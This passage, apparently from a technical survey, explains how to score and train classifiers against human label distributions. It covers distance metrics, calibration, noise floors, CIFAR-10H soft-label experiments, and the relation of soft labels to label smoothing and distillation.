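Label smoothing also gives the chosen label 90% but spreads the rest evenly, so the gain of about four points comes from knowing which alternatives are plausible. GLLE did far worse than the hard labels it started from. Sugiyama and Uchida attribute this to the difficulty of finding truly similar items in data with thousands of features. GLLE did better on pen-written digits, which have only 16 features. With 500 training examples, its accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 90.0% for hard labels, but with 2,500 it was 92.6%, compared with 97.9%.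 On the photographs, LIB was less accurate than GLLE, at 28.4%, and its results varied widely between runs.

The "full distributions" in this experiment came from a neural network, not from people. Sugiyama and Uchida trained it on the original labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew each hard label at random from those probabilities and also used them to pick the most likely alternatives. The network agreed with CIFAR-10's own labels on only 57% of test photographs, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures how well the method would recover human opinion, or whether annotators could name the right alternatives.

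A researcher could use CIFAR-10H to test label enhancement directly by keeping one vote per photograph, recovering a distribution from it, and comparing the result with the remaining votes. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Sugiyama and Uchida did this.

Collins and colleagues provide the closest evidence, using probabilities they collected from people. The probability that annotators gave their top label and the number of labels they ruled out both tracked how divided the CIFAR-10H votes were. Annotators can therefore supply useful information about the labels they didn't choose. However, this evidence comes from averaging about six people per photograph, while Sugiyama and Uchida's method is meant for projects with only one label per item.

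## Scoring a model against human label distributions

Once a project has label distributions for its test items, it needs a score for how closely a model's predictions match them. Accuracy against the majority label doesn't measure this, because it uses only the model's most probable label. For the abusive comment that three of five annotators called moderate and two called severe, model A might give "moderate" 95% and "severe" 3%, while model B gives them 55% and 35%. Accuracy counts both as correct. But a platform that flags any comment with more than a 1/6 chance of being severe would flag this one with model B and not with model A.

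### Four distances and one comment

Let pₖ be the share of annotators who chose label k and qₖ the model's probability for it. Four common scores measure the distance between them, and for all four a lower score is better:

- KL divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).
- Brier score, Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)².
- Manhattan distance, Σₖ |qₖ − pₖ|, which is twice the total variation distance.
- Wasserstein distance, for labels with an order. It is the least probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For evenly spaced labels, it equals the sum of the gaps between the two running totals.

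| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | KL | Brier | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | | | | |
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.260 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.015 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Model A's Brier score is 0.02² + 0.35² + 0.37². Its Wasserstein distance is 0.39, the sum of the gaps between the annotators' running totals (0, 0.60 and 1) and the model's (0.02, 0.97 and 1).

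Model B does best on all four scores, but the scores weigh its errors differently. It assigns 10% to "mild", which nobody chose, and this error accounts for two thirds of its Brier score. KL divergence has no term for a label that nobody chose, so it penalises model B only for the probability missing from the other two labels.

Wasserstein distance is the only one of the four that depends on the order of the labels. Suppose one model gives this comment 100% "moderate" and another gives it 40% "mild" and 60% "moderate". Both have a Manhattan distance of 0.8 from the human distribution. The first model has a Wasserstein distance of 0.4 because it puts the 40% that should be on "severe" one step away, and the second has a distance of 0.8 because it puts that 40% two steps away.

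### Where the distances mislead

Cross-entropy includes the entropy of the human labels, so a perfect prediction for the comment above scores 0.673, while an 80/20 prediction for a comment on which everyone agrees scores 0.223. This entropy is the same for every model, so it doesn't change their ranking on one dataset, but it makes scores from different datasets incomparable.

Cross-entropy and KL divergence also heavily penalise near-certain predictions when people disagree. If people split 90/10, a prediction of 99.9/0.1 is about 10 percentage points off and one of 50/50 is 40 points off, yet both have a KL divergence of 0.37. For a prediction of 100/0, the score depends on the number that the software substitutes for the zero. The KL divergence is 1.06 if that number is a millionth and 2.44 if it is a trillionth. One such item can therefore determine which of two similar models scores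 better.

In *Soft Metrics for Evaluation with Disagreements*, Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) concluded that cross-entropy can give paradoxical results, and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance behave more intuitively on tasks with two labels. The organisers of a contest on learning from disagreement later moved beyond cross-entropy and tested new metrics, as Leonardelli (2025) reports in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*.

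Manhattan distance can give an overconfident model a better score when the reference comes from a small panel. Suppose again that people split 90/10, and five annotators label each item. All five choose the common label for 59% of items. A model that predicts 90/10 is on average 0.236 away from the panel's label shares, while one that predicts 100/0 is 0.200 away.

A score is proper if, on average, no prediction scores better than the true distribution. Brier score, cross-entropy and KL divergence are proper at any panel size, and *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) uses all three for this reason. Total variation distance is proper only if the panel is so large that its label shares equal the population's, although Baan and colleagues call it proper. For datasets with three to five labels per item, the Brier score is the safest default because it is proper and always finite.

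### Whether the model knows which items divide people

Entropy correlation measures whether a model is least certain about the items that divide people, which matters to a project that wants to send disputed items to a human reviewer. It is the correlation, across all items, between the entropy of the annotators' label shares and the entropy of the model's prediction. Plank traces the measure to Uma and colleagues in 2020. They used Pearson's correlation, while *Same Target, Different Basins* uses Spearman's, which compares only the rankings. Kohli tried both on ChaosNLI and reached the same conclusions with each.

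Entropy correlation does not depend on which label the model rates most likely. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where 20% of people would answer yes and the model predicts 80%. The two distributions have the same entropy but favor opposite answers. The correlation does not depend on scale either, so a model whose entropies are all half the human ones gets a perfect correlation of 1. It therefore has to be reported with one of the distances. A distance is not enough by itself, because a model can lower its average distance by becoming less certain about everything, without identifying which items people disagree on.

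### Calibration error when annotators disagree

As described earlier, Baan and colleagues object to expected calibration error because, when annotators disagree, it penalises a model for outputting the exact share who chose each label. Such a model can reduce the error only by becoming more certain than the annotators, so no model can both match them and have zero calibration error.

They propose three replacements that compare the model with the annotators item by item:

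- Entropy error is the model's entropy minus the annotators' entropy. It is −0.44 for model A on the example comment, which means the model is too certain, and +0.25 for model B.
- Distribution error is the total variation distance, 0.37 for model A and 0.10 for model B.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the annotators do. Models A and B both get the order right.

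Baan and colleagues applied these to RoBERTa on the photo-caption pairs in ChaosNLI, before and after temperature scaling.

| Score | RoBERTa | After temperature scaling | Annotators' exact shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

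Temperature scaling almost eliminated the model's calibration error against majority labels, but it moved the predictions only slightly closer to the annotators' label distributions. It produced fewer very bad predictions and also fewer very good ones. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain. The researchers had picked the temperature that gave the lowest expected calibration error on the test items. Their result therefore shows that a low calibration error against majority labels is a poor sign that a model matches people, but it doesn't show how well a temperature fitted to the annotators' label distributions would do.

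Kohli's experiments show that the choice of score can reverse a conclusion about which model is better. They compared a model trained on majority labels with one trained on the share of 100 annotators who chose each label. The majority-trained model had the lower expected calibration error (0.036 against 0.098), but the other had the lower Brier score against the annotators' shares (0.079 against 0.118). Lower is better for both scores.

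Calibration error can be misleading when it is measured against majority labels. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, simulated a yes-or-no task with known probabilities and a model that output them exactly. When Leznik rounded each probability to a hard label, the model's calibration error was 0.115 and stayed there as the data grew from 500 to 10,000 items. Leznik also notes that if each label is instead drawn at random from the true probabilities, the error shrinks towards zero with more data. Leznik's own measure groups items with similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with its average soft label. The perfect model scores exactly zero on this measure. Kohli uses a similar measure for each label separately.

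A model can be calibrated in this sense and still be useless. If it predicts the dataset's average shares for every item, its predictions are right on average but say nothing about any item. The Brier score catches this, because one can split it into parts:

Brier score ≈ calibration error − resolution + variation between items

Resolution measures how well the model's predictions separate items with different label shares. The last term is the score of a model that always predicts the average, which is 0.247 on Kohli's test items. The majority-trained model had a calibration error of 0.033 and a resolution of 0.160, while the model trained on shares had 0.005 and 0.171. About 70% of the improvement in the Brier score came from better calibration, and the rest came from higher resolution. Adjusting a finished model might also give the calibration improvement.

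### The noise floor

Even a perfect model shows some error when the reference comes from a few annotators. For the Brier score, this noise floor equals the sampling error calculated earlier. For any other score, one can simulate it:

1. Take the best available estimate of each test item's label distribution, ideally from a large panel.
2. Draw m random votes per item from that distribution, where m is the number of annotators per item in the real test set.
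3. Score the distribution itself against the simulated votes, as though it were a model's prediction.
4. Average over all items, and repeat to see how much the result varies.

For an item that splits people 60/40, the floors are:

| Annotators in the reference | Brier | KL | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.117 | 0.332 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.078 |

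Model B's scores on the example comment (0.015, 0.11 and 0.20) are all below the floors for five annotators. These low scores are luck, because even a perfect model would do worse on average. A single comment with five votes therefore can't show that a model is good, but an average over thousands of comments can, if we compare it with the floor instead of zero. Manhattan distance needs the most care because its floor only halves when the number of annotators quadruples.

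To check whether the model trained on shares had only learned the habits of its 100 annotators, Kohli retrained it on the labels of 80 and tested it on the other 20. Its KL divergence rose from 0.136 to 0.171. With K labels and m annotators, the floor is roughly (K − 1)/(2m), which is 0.01 for 100 annotators and 0.05 for 20, so the smaller reference panel alone can explain the rise.

To see how far RoBERTa was from the best realistic result, Baan and colleagues simulated two classifiers, each of which predicted the label shares of 20 annotators drawn from the 100. The two had almost the same spread of distribution errors, with a KL divergence of 0.004 between them. RoBERTa's errors were far larger, with a divergence of 0.688 from the first classifier's, or 0.611 after temperature scaling. The comparison slightly favors the simulated classifiers because their 20 annotators were among the 100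 used as the reference. This makes their squared error a third lower than if the 20 were separate from the 100, but RoBERTa's gap is much too large for that to matter.

The error rate also has a floor. If the right answer is whatever a randomly chosen annotator says, the lowest possible error on an item is one minus the largest label share, or 40% for the example comment. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates this floor for GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled for emotion by about 3.4 annotators each. With the labels grouped into seven classes, the estimate was 0.258 from the raw shares and 0.391 after correcting for the disagreement that small panels miss. The estimated share of a standard classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the method. The most cautious estimate,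 which also discounts careless labels, is that at least a third were unavoidable. Inoshita uses half of each item's annotators to estimate the floor and the other half to score the classifier, so that chance agreement among the same votes doesn't affect both.

### Comparing a model with one person

A simpler check is to hold out one annotator and see whether the model predicts the others' labels better than that person does. A model can beat the average annotator on this check just by predicting the majority label. On an item that splits 60/40, two randomly chosen annotators agree 52% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular label agrees with a random annotator 60% of the time. Agreement between annotators is therefore not an upper limit on the model's score.

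Comparing a model with one person is even more lopsided when the score is a distance between distributions. One person's vote counts as a 100% prediction, so its average Brier score against a true 60/40 split is 0.48 (lower is better). Predicting 50/50 without reading the item scores 0.02. Comparing the model with panels of different sizes is more informative, as Li, Yu and Li did when they worked out how many people a panel of 32 language models was equivalent to.

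When annotators barely agree, a useless model may look as good as a person. *AltRA-Test* (2026) develops a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. It therefore includes simulations in which human agreement is very low and the model answers at random or always gives the most frequent label. Any held-out comparison should include such a baseline.

### Separating stable opinions from slips

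Some votes are mistakes, but the noise floor counts every vote as an opinion. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) scores classifiers against each annotator's "primary label", the label that person would choose most often if asked many times. It estimates this label from cases where the same person labelled the same item twice. The Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million online comments, labelled as toxic or not, has about 100,000 such repeats.

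Suppose an annotator departs from their primary label with probability f. Two answers to the same question differ if exactly one of them departs, so the rate of self-contradiction is r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In one group of contested comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is 17.6%. With two labels, the corrected share of a label with observed share p is

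(p − f) / (1 − 2f)

or zero if that is negative. A 60/40 split becomes 65/35. (The worked example in the paper gives 54% and 28%, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues train a model to predict each annotator's answers, as a film service predicts ratings, and treat its errors as slips.

They then draw ten labels per item from the corrected shares and score a classifier's single prediction against each. The table shows results for a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label and so scores perfectly on an ordinary test. ROC AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5.

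| Task | Measure | Against all votes | After removing estimated slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in context | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

A toxicity classifier scored 0.973 on the ordinary test but 0.726 against people's stable labels. Its recall, the share of "toxic" labels that it predicted, fell from 0.827 to 0.499, because about half of the stable "toxic" labels were on comments that the majority found acceptable.

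Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary classifier's scores as the best that any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which depends on ranking. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would get a higher ROC AUC than one that only outputs yes or no. On comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, the correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy between the ordinary labels and the annotators' most frequent answers.

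They also object to judging a classifier only by how far its predictions are from the label distribution. A platform has to remove a comment or leave it up, so a model that predicts a 60/40 split perfectly will still lead to a decision that 40% of people reject. The corrected accuracy measures how many people would accept the decisions, while the distance measures how well the model predicts how many would object.

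### Scoring agreed and disputed items separately

An average over a whole test set can hide poor performance on the disputed part. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) therefore uses different scores for questions people mostly agreed on and questions they disputed. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, two families of models that read images and text, answered five yes-or-no questions about each of 300 TikTok posts related to a German state election. People agreed well on whether a post was political or about Saxony, so the paper scores those answers against the majority label with F1. People disagreed more about whether a post was intolerant, entertaining or thought-provoking, so it scores those answers with the Brier score and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, so it stays finite when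 one contains a zero.

On the agreed questions, the largest model in each family was the best or close to it. On whether a post was intolerant, the middle-sized models matched the annotators best:

| Model | Brier score, "intolerant" |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B / 12B / 27B | 0.37 / 0.17 / 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 3B / 7B / 72B | 0.23 / 0.12 / 0.20 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't make a model sensitive to disagreement. The evidence is thin, since the largest Qwen model did best on the other two disputed questions. Each model's probability is also only its average answer over five runs, so both the predictions and the reference are noisy. A clearer result is that all six models did worse than always predicting 50% on whether a post was entertaining. Their Brier scores were between 0.26 and 0.38, while always predicting 50% would score at most 0.25, because these scores use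 only the probability of "yes".

Splitting by question groups disputed posts with many on which everyone agrees. Splitting by item avoids this, but a panel of five can be unanimous by chance on an item that divides people, so it's better to sort the items with some of the votes and score the model with the others. Riedler and colleagues broke down accuracy by how many of their annotators agreed, and compared predicted distributions with human ones. Every model was further from the annotators when judging the photo than when judging the caption, even among pairs with a neutral majority label.

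*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) found that models agreed more with people on the aspects of a city scene on which people agreed with each other. It suggests that if people agree and the model doesn't, the model is probably missing something visible in the picture. It also suggests that if the model matches the consensus answer on a question that divides people, it may be giving its usual answer without reflecting the range of human views.

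## Training image classifiers on human label distributions

Much of the evidence for soft-label training comes from small photographs because the CIFAR-10H dataset has about 50 human labels for each of its 10,000 images. That is enough to estimate each image's label distribution well and to test what a network loses when it learns only from majority labels.

### One training step

Suppose 35 of 50 annotators call a blurry photograph a cat and 15 call it a dog, so its soft label is 70/30. The loss is the cross-entropy between the annotators' shares pₖ and the probabilities qₖ, which the network gets by applying the softmax formula to its raw scores zₖ. Since log qₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and the shares sum to one, the loss equals

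−Σₖ pₖ zₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as each score rises. Differentiating the two terms gives −pₖ and qₖ, so

∂loss/∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each class score is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Each training step adjusts the network's weights to move the scores in the opposite direction. Geng's linear model follows the same rule, but a network also changes the features it computes from the image.

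If the network currently predicts 90% cat and 10% dog, the two targets push it in opposite directions:

| Target (cat / dog) | Gradient for "cat" | Gradient for "dog" | Result of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label, 100/0 | −0.10 | +0.10 | More certain of "cat" |
| Soft label, 70/30 | +0.20 | −0.20 | Less certain of "cat" |

Singh and colleagues illustrate the effect with one example from each of three datasets. Where annotators disagreed, the model trained on soft labels predicted a distribution similar to that of the human labels, while the model trained on majority labels put almost all of its probability on one label.

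### Sampling one vote at a time

The shares don't have to appear in the loss at all. Each time the network sees the photograph, the training program can draw one of the 50 votes at random and treat it as a hard label. In the example, 70% of draws are "cat", with a gradient of −0.1 for the cat score, and 30% are "dog", with a gradient of +0.9. The average is

0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2

which is exactly the soft-label gradient. This holds for any shares and any prediction, because the drawn label, written as a one and zeros, equals the shares on average.

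Individual steps are noisier, though. Let e be the drawn label written that way. The average squared length of the gradient is

E‖q − e‖² = ‖q − p‖² + (1 − Σₖ pₖ²)

In the example this is 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50. The second term, the extra variance from sampling, is zero when the annotators are unanimous and grows as they disagree. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh set out this result in *Same Target, Different Basins* and checked it in a real network, where the correlation between annotators' disagreement about an image and the variance of the last layer's gradient was 0.94.

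### How CIFAR-10H came about

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so people disagree about them often enough for the share of labels in each category to be informative. Each of 2,571 crowd workers sorted 200 images into the ten categories for $1.50. The researchers shuffled the positions of the labels, inserted an obvious image every 20 trials, and removed the 14 people who got too many of those wrong, which left 47 to 63 labels per image. About 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement, so a larger project could save money by collecting many labels only for the difficult ones.

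They then trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 of these images at a time, once using the share of annotators who chose each label as targets and once using CIFAR-10's original single labels. They tested the networks on other images, including the 50,000 that CIFAR-10 normally reserves for training. The test set least similar to the training images, ImageNet-Far, contained loosely related animals and objects, such as zebras that counted as "horse" and gazelles that counted as "deer".

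| Test images | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, original labels | Loss, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The figures are averages over the eight networks, and the loss here is measured against the true category. Soft labels improved both accuracy and loss for every network on every test set, including those between these two in difficulty. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right, which explains why the loss improved much more than the accuracy.

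Some of the accuracy gain may come from the fifty votes correcting wrong original labels, rather than from the use of soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) raise this objection in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. In a controlled test on images of digits, they found that soft labels still improved accuracy, but improved calibration on difficult images more.

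### What each image's own shares add

In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned networks already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They used 9,000 CIFAR-10H images with several kinds of target, then measured the loss on the remaining 1,000 against the share of annotators who chose each label. The table shows results for three of the eight networks.

| Targets for the extra training | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
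|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Original labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Average shares for the image's category | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| The image's own shares | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| One vote sampled from the image's shares on each pass | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The third row uses only ten soft labels, each the average for one category. The label for "cat", for example, gives some probability to "dog" because people sometimes confuse the two. In these three networks, using the ten averages achieved 60–75% of the improvement over the original labels that came from using each image's own vote shares. The rest of the improvement required information about individual images, such as which cats look like dogs. A project can estimate ten averages from far fewer votes than 10,000 separate distributions, which lowers the cost of labeling.

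Sampled votes did as well as shares, as the gradient calculation predicts. On the true categories, the extra training with human shares didn't lower accuracy, and the loss was about the same as with the original labels or slightly higher. For networks already trained on 50,000 images, the extra training therefore improved the match to people but not classification.

### Adversarial changes

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Peterson and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which computes how each pixel affects the loss and shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. They limited the shift to 4 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255.

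After this attack, average accuracy was 21% for the networks with extra training on the original labels and 25% for those with extra training on human shares. Accuracy was higher with human shares for five networks, lower for two and equal for one. Training on human shares also halved the loss, from 5.7 to 2.8. A stronger attack, which repeats the step many times, reduced accuracy to 0% with the original labels and 1% with human shares, though the loss rose much more slowly with human shares.

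Training on human labels lowers a network's loss under attack, but a less confident network has a lower loss whenever it is wrong, whether or not it is harder to fool. The attacked networks still misclassified three quarters of the images under the weak attack and nearly all of them under the strong one. Peterson and colleagues' conclusion that human labels make networks more robust to attack therefore holds for the loss, but soft labels should not be expected to protect against deliberate attacks.

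### A comparison that uses the same votes throughout

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh give a cleaner comparison of targets because their majority labels came from the same votes as their soft labels, so corrected labels can't explain a difference between the two. They trained a fairly small network, ResNet-18, from scratch on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the other 2,000, repeating this with ten random splits. They also tried label smoothing and mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.

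| Training target | Loss against annotators | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.194 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.150 | 0.25 |
| Soft label | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.155 | 0.39 |
| One sampled vote per pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.155 | 0.39 |

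Soft labels beat majority labels on every measure. They improved accuracy by 1.2 points, about the same gain that Peterson and colleagues found. The gain is small but probably real, since accuracy varied by about one point between runs. Calibration improved much more. Label smoothing, which softens every image's label by the same amount, improved the loss but was worst at identifying the images people disagree on.

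The entropy of the annotators' labels contributes 0.154 to each loss. The rest is the KL divergence, which fell by a little over a third, from 0.575 with majority labels to 0.356 with soft labels. The network's predictions were still far from the shares of people who chose each label, which isn't surprising with only 8,000 training images.

Mixup had the highest accuracy and the best Brier score without using any information about annotator disagreement. Its lead in Brier score was too small to mean much, however, and it was the worst calibrated. No model in the comparison was trained with both mixup and the annotators' label distributions, so the results don't show whether the gains from the two methods add up.

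As a check, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the distributions between images, which kept the overall amount of disagreement the same. Accuracy fell to 12% and the loss rose to 2.297, about what guessing among ten labels would give. They conclude that each image must keep its own distribution. But the test is harsher than it needs to be, because about nine times in ten the shuffle also gives an image the wrong top label, and no network could learn from that. Shuffling only among images of the same category would isolate the effect of the disagreement. Peterson and colleagues did something close to this when they used category averages, and found that an image's own distribution helps but isn't essential.

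A project that already has a network trained on majority labels can get much of the calibration gain without retraining it. Tao and colleagues applied temperature scaling to two networks on CIFAR-10H. They fitted the temperature to approximate soft labels made from majority labels alone, and measured calibration against votes sampled from the annotators' vote shares. Calibration error fell from 4.29% to 1.57% for one network and from 4.48% to 2.37% for the other. When they had the real votes, fitting the temperature to individual votes worked as well as fitting it to the vote shares. But using a single temperature for all images does little to identify the images people disagree about.

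### Five votes or fifty

Because few projects can afford 50 votes per image, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated smaller panels by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes at random from each image's vote shares. They compared three ways of using the votes: averaging them into a soft label, sampling one at random on each pass through the data, and rotating through them in a fixed order, one per pass. The table gives the loss on the test images, measured against the full panel's vote shares.

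| Votes per image | Soft label | Random vote | Votes in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Single votes did better at every panel size. Since the average gradient is the same, the advantage must come from the path training takes. A plausible explanation is that five votes give a badly wrong target for many images, and a network can memorise that target if it sees the same one on every pass. Changing votes add noise, which makes memorising harder. Consistent with this, single votes helped more on images whose small-panel shares were further from the full panel's, although the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16).

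Training on votes drawn from the full distributions worked better when the votes were redrawn more often. Drawing a new vote on every pass gave a loss of 0.503. Keeping each vote for 5, 10 or 50 passes raised the loss to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669, the last close to the loss with majority labels. Each run had 200 passes, so when votes were kept for 50 passes, the network trained on only four votes per image.

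These differences could still be partly luck. Each setting had only five runs, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for 12 comparisons, which included those for a second fixed order of rotation. In nine of the 12, single votes did better in all five runs. With soft labels, the loss should fall as votes are added, but it was higher with 50 votes than with 25. Fifty simulated votes should also do nearly as well as the roughly 50 real ones, but their loss was 0.563, against 0.510 for the real votes. Chance variation between settings is evidently about as large as the effect of the method, so rows are hard to compare with each other. Methods within a row are easier to compare because they share the same splits.

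Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also found that training on single sampled votes leads to "flatter" solutions, meaning that the loss rises less steeply when the weights change a little. Their measure of steepness was 105 for sampled votes and 242 for soft labels. Flatness, which some researchers associate with better performance on new data, does not guarantee it. The network trained on shuffled distributions was the flattest, at 18, but had learned nothing. Sampled votes also made the network slightly better at recognising that an image came from a different dataset. One measure of this, on which guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.810 to 0.819.

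These results come from one dataset and one small network. Simulated votes also differ from votes from a real small panel, in which the same few people label many images and bring the same habits to each. Still, the advice to rotate through the votes is easy to follow, because any program that trains on hard labels can do it without a special loss function.

### When a majority vote is the safer choice

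Whether to combine the votes before training depends partly on how well one can model the annotators. In the two-label model of Cheng and colleagues, each annotator answers +1 instead of −1 with a probability that depends on the score ⟨θ, x⟩, the sum of the image's features x weighted by θ:

σ(⟨θ, x⟩) = 1 / (1 + exp(−⟨θ, x⟩))

The direction of θ determines the top label, and its length determines how confident the prediction is. Let m be the number of annotators per image. With many images, the theory gives these results:

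| | Trained on all votes | Trained on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length, if the model of annotators is right | Correct | Too long by a factor that grows as √m |
| Variance of the direction, if the model is right | Shrinks as 1/m | Shrinks as 1/√m |
| Variance of the direction, if the model is wrong | Stops shrinking | Shrinks as 1/√m |

The excess length can be seen in the score for a single image. If 60% of people would answer +1, the right score is 0.41. The majority of a five-person panel would answer +1 with probability 68%, so matching it requires a score of 0.77. For a panel of 51, the score has to be 2.5.

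Majority voting also discards information about the direction. With 51 annotators, an image on which 80% of people agree and one on which 95% agree get the same majority label practically every time, so majority labels don't distinguish them. Only images with a nearly even split remain informative, and with m annotators per image, these make up roughly 1/√m of the data.

No training method can recover the right length from majority labels alone. Cheng and colleagues prove that for any length, some combination of panel size and rule for how annotators answer would produce exactly the same majority labels. A project therefore needs either some individual votes or an outside assumption about how annotators behave. The approximate soft labels that Tao and colleagues used rely on such an assumption, which happened to suit CIFAR-10H.

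Majority voting is useful when only the top label matters and nobody knows how the annotators answer (last row of the table). The training formula may get the link between score and answer wrong, for example by treating all annotators as equally reliable when some are guessing. This adds an error to the direction of θ that remains even when more annotators reduce the error from random votes. Majority labels avoid the error from the wrong formula because the vote depends mainly on which answer is more common. Voting also loses little information when most images are close to an even split, since nearly all of them stay informative after the vote. On easy tasks voting can do harm, because the majority labels may separate the two classes perfectly, and the length of θ then grows without limit.

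A third option, if a project knows who cast each vote, is to estimate each annotator's reliability and multiply the classifier's score by it. A reliability of zero means the annotator is guessing, and a very large value means the annotator is always right. Cheng and colleagues show that if the reliabilities are estimated well, training on all the votes regains the faster 1/m rate.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. On 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels each, the classifier trained on all votes was more accurate and better calibrated than the one trained on majority labels. On CIFAR-10H, which they turned into yes-or-no questions such as "is this a cat?", the two classifiers barely differed, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. A gap appeared when they kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of annotators agreed. In both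 experiments they fitted a simple classifier to features from an already trained network. That may be why they saw so little difference on the full set, where Gheibi and Ghazizadeh saw a large one. A classifier with 40 features can't memorise thousands of majority labels and become overconfident on all of them, as a whole network trained from scratch can.

The theory assumes that all annotators share one θ and differ only in how noisily they apply it. This assumption fits labeling blurry photographs better than labeling offensive comments, where two groups may weigh the same features differently.

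Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) find in *To Aggregate or Not?* that separate labels are preferable when there are few annotators or when annotators make many errors. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' model, in which the advantage of separate labels grows with the number of annotators. The results probably differ because the studies have different goals. Wei and colleagues treat annotators as imperfect reporters of a correct label. A large enough panel will usually vote for that label, and in that case separate labels add little. If the goal is to predict how people would answer, the vote becomes more misleading as the panel grows.

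## Human soft labels compared with label smoothing and distillation

Training on human soft labels gives the network information about which items people disagree on, and it also avoids pushing the network's confidence towards 100% on every item. Label smoothing and distillation also soften the targets, but without collecting extra human labels. If they work as well as human soft labels, the benefit comes from the softer targets, and a project doesn't need to pay for the extra labels.

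### Three soft targets for two photographs

Label smoothing moves a fixed amount of probability α away from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all K labels. With yₖ equal to 1 for the majority label and 0 for the others, the target for label k is

sₖ = (1 − α) yₖ + α/K

Distillation needs two networks. Engineers first train one, called the teacher, usually on hard labels. They then train a second, usually smaller one, called the student, on the teacher's probabilities. If vₖ is the teacher's raw score for label k, the target is

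tₖ = exp(vₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

This is the formula for temperature scaling, but here a T above 1 makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training. The student uses the same T during training and T = 1 afterwards. In the usual recipe its loss also includes the hard labels:

(1 − β) H(y, q) + β T² H(t, q at temperature T)

The factor T² makes up for the gradients of the second term, which shrink as 1/T².

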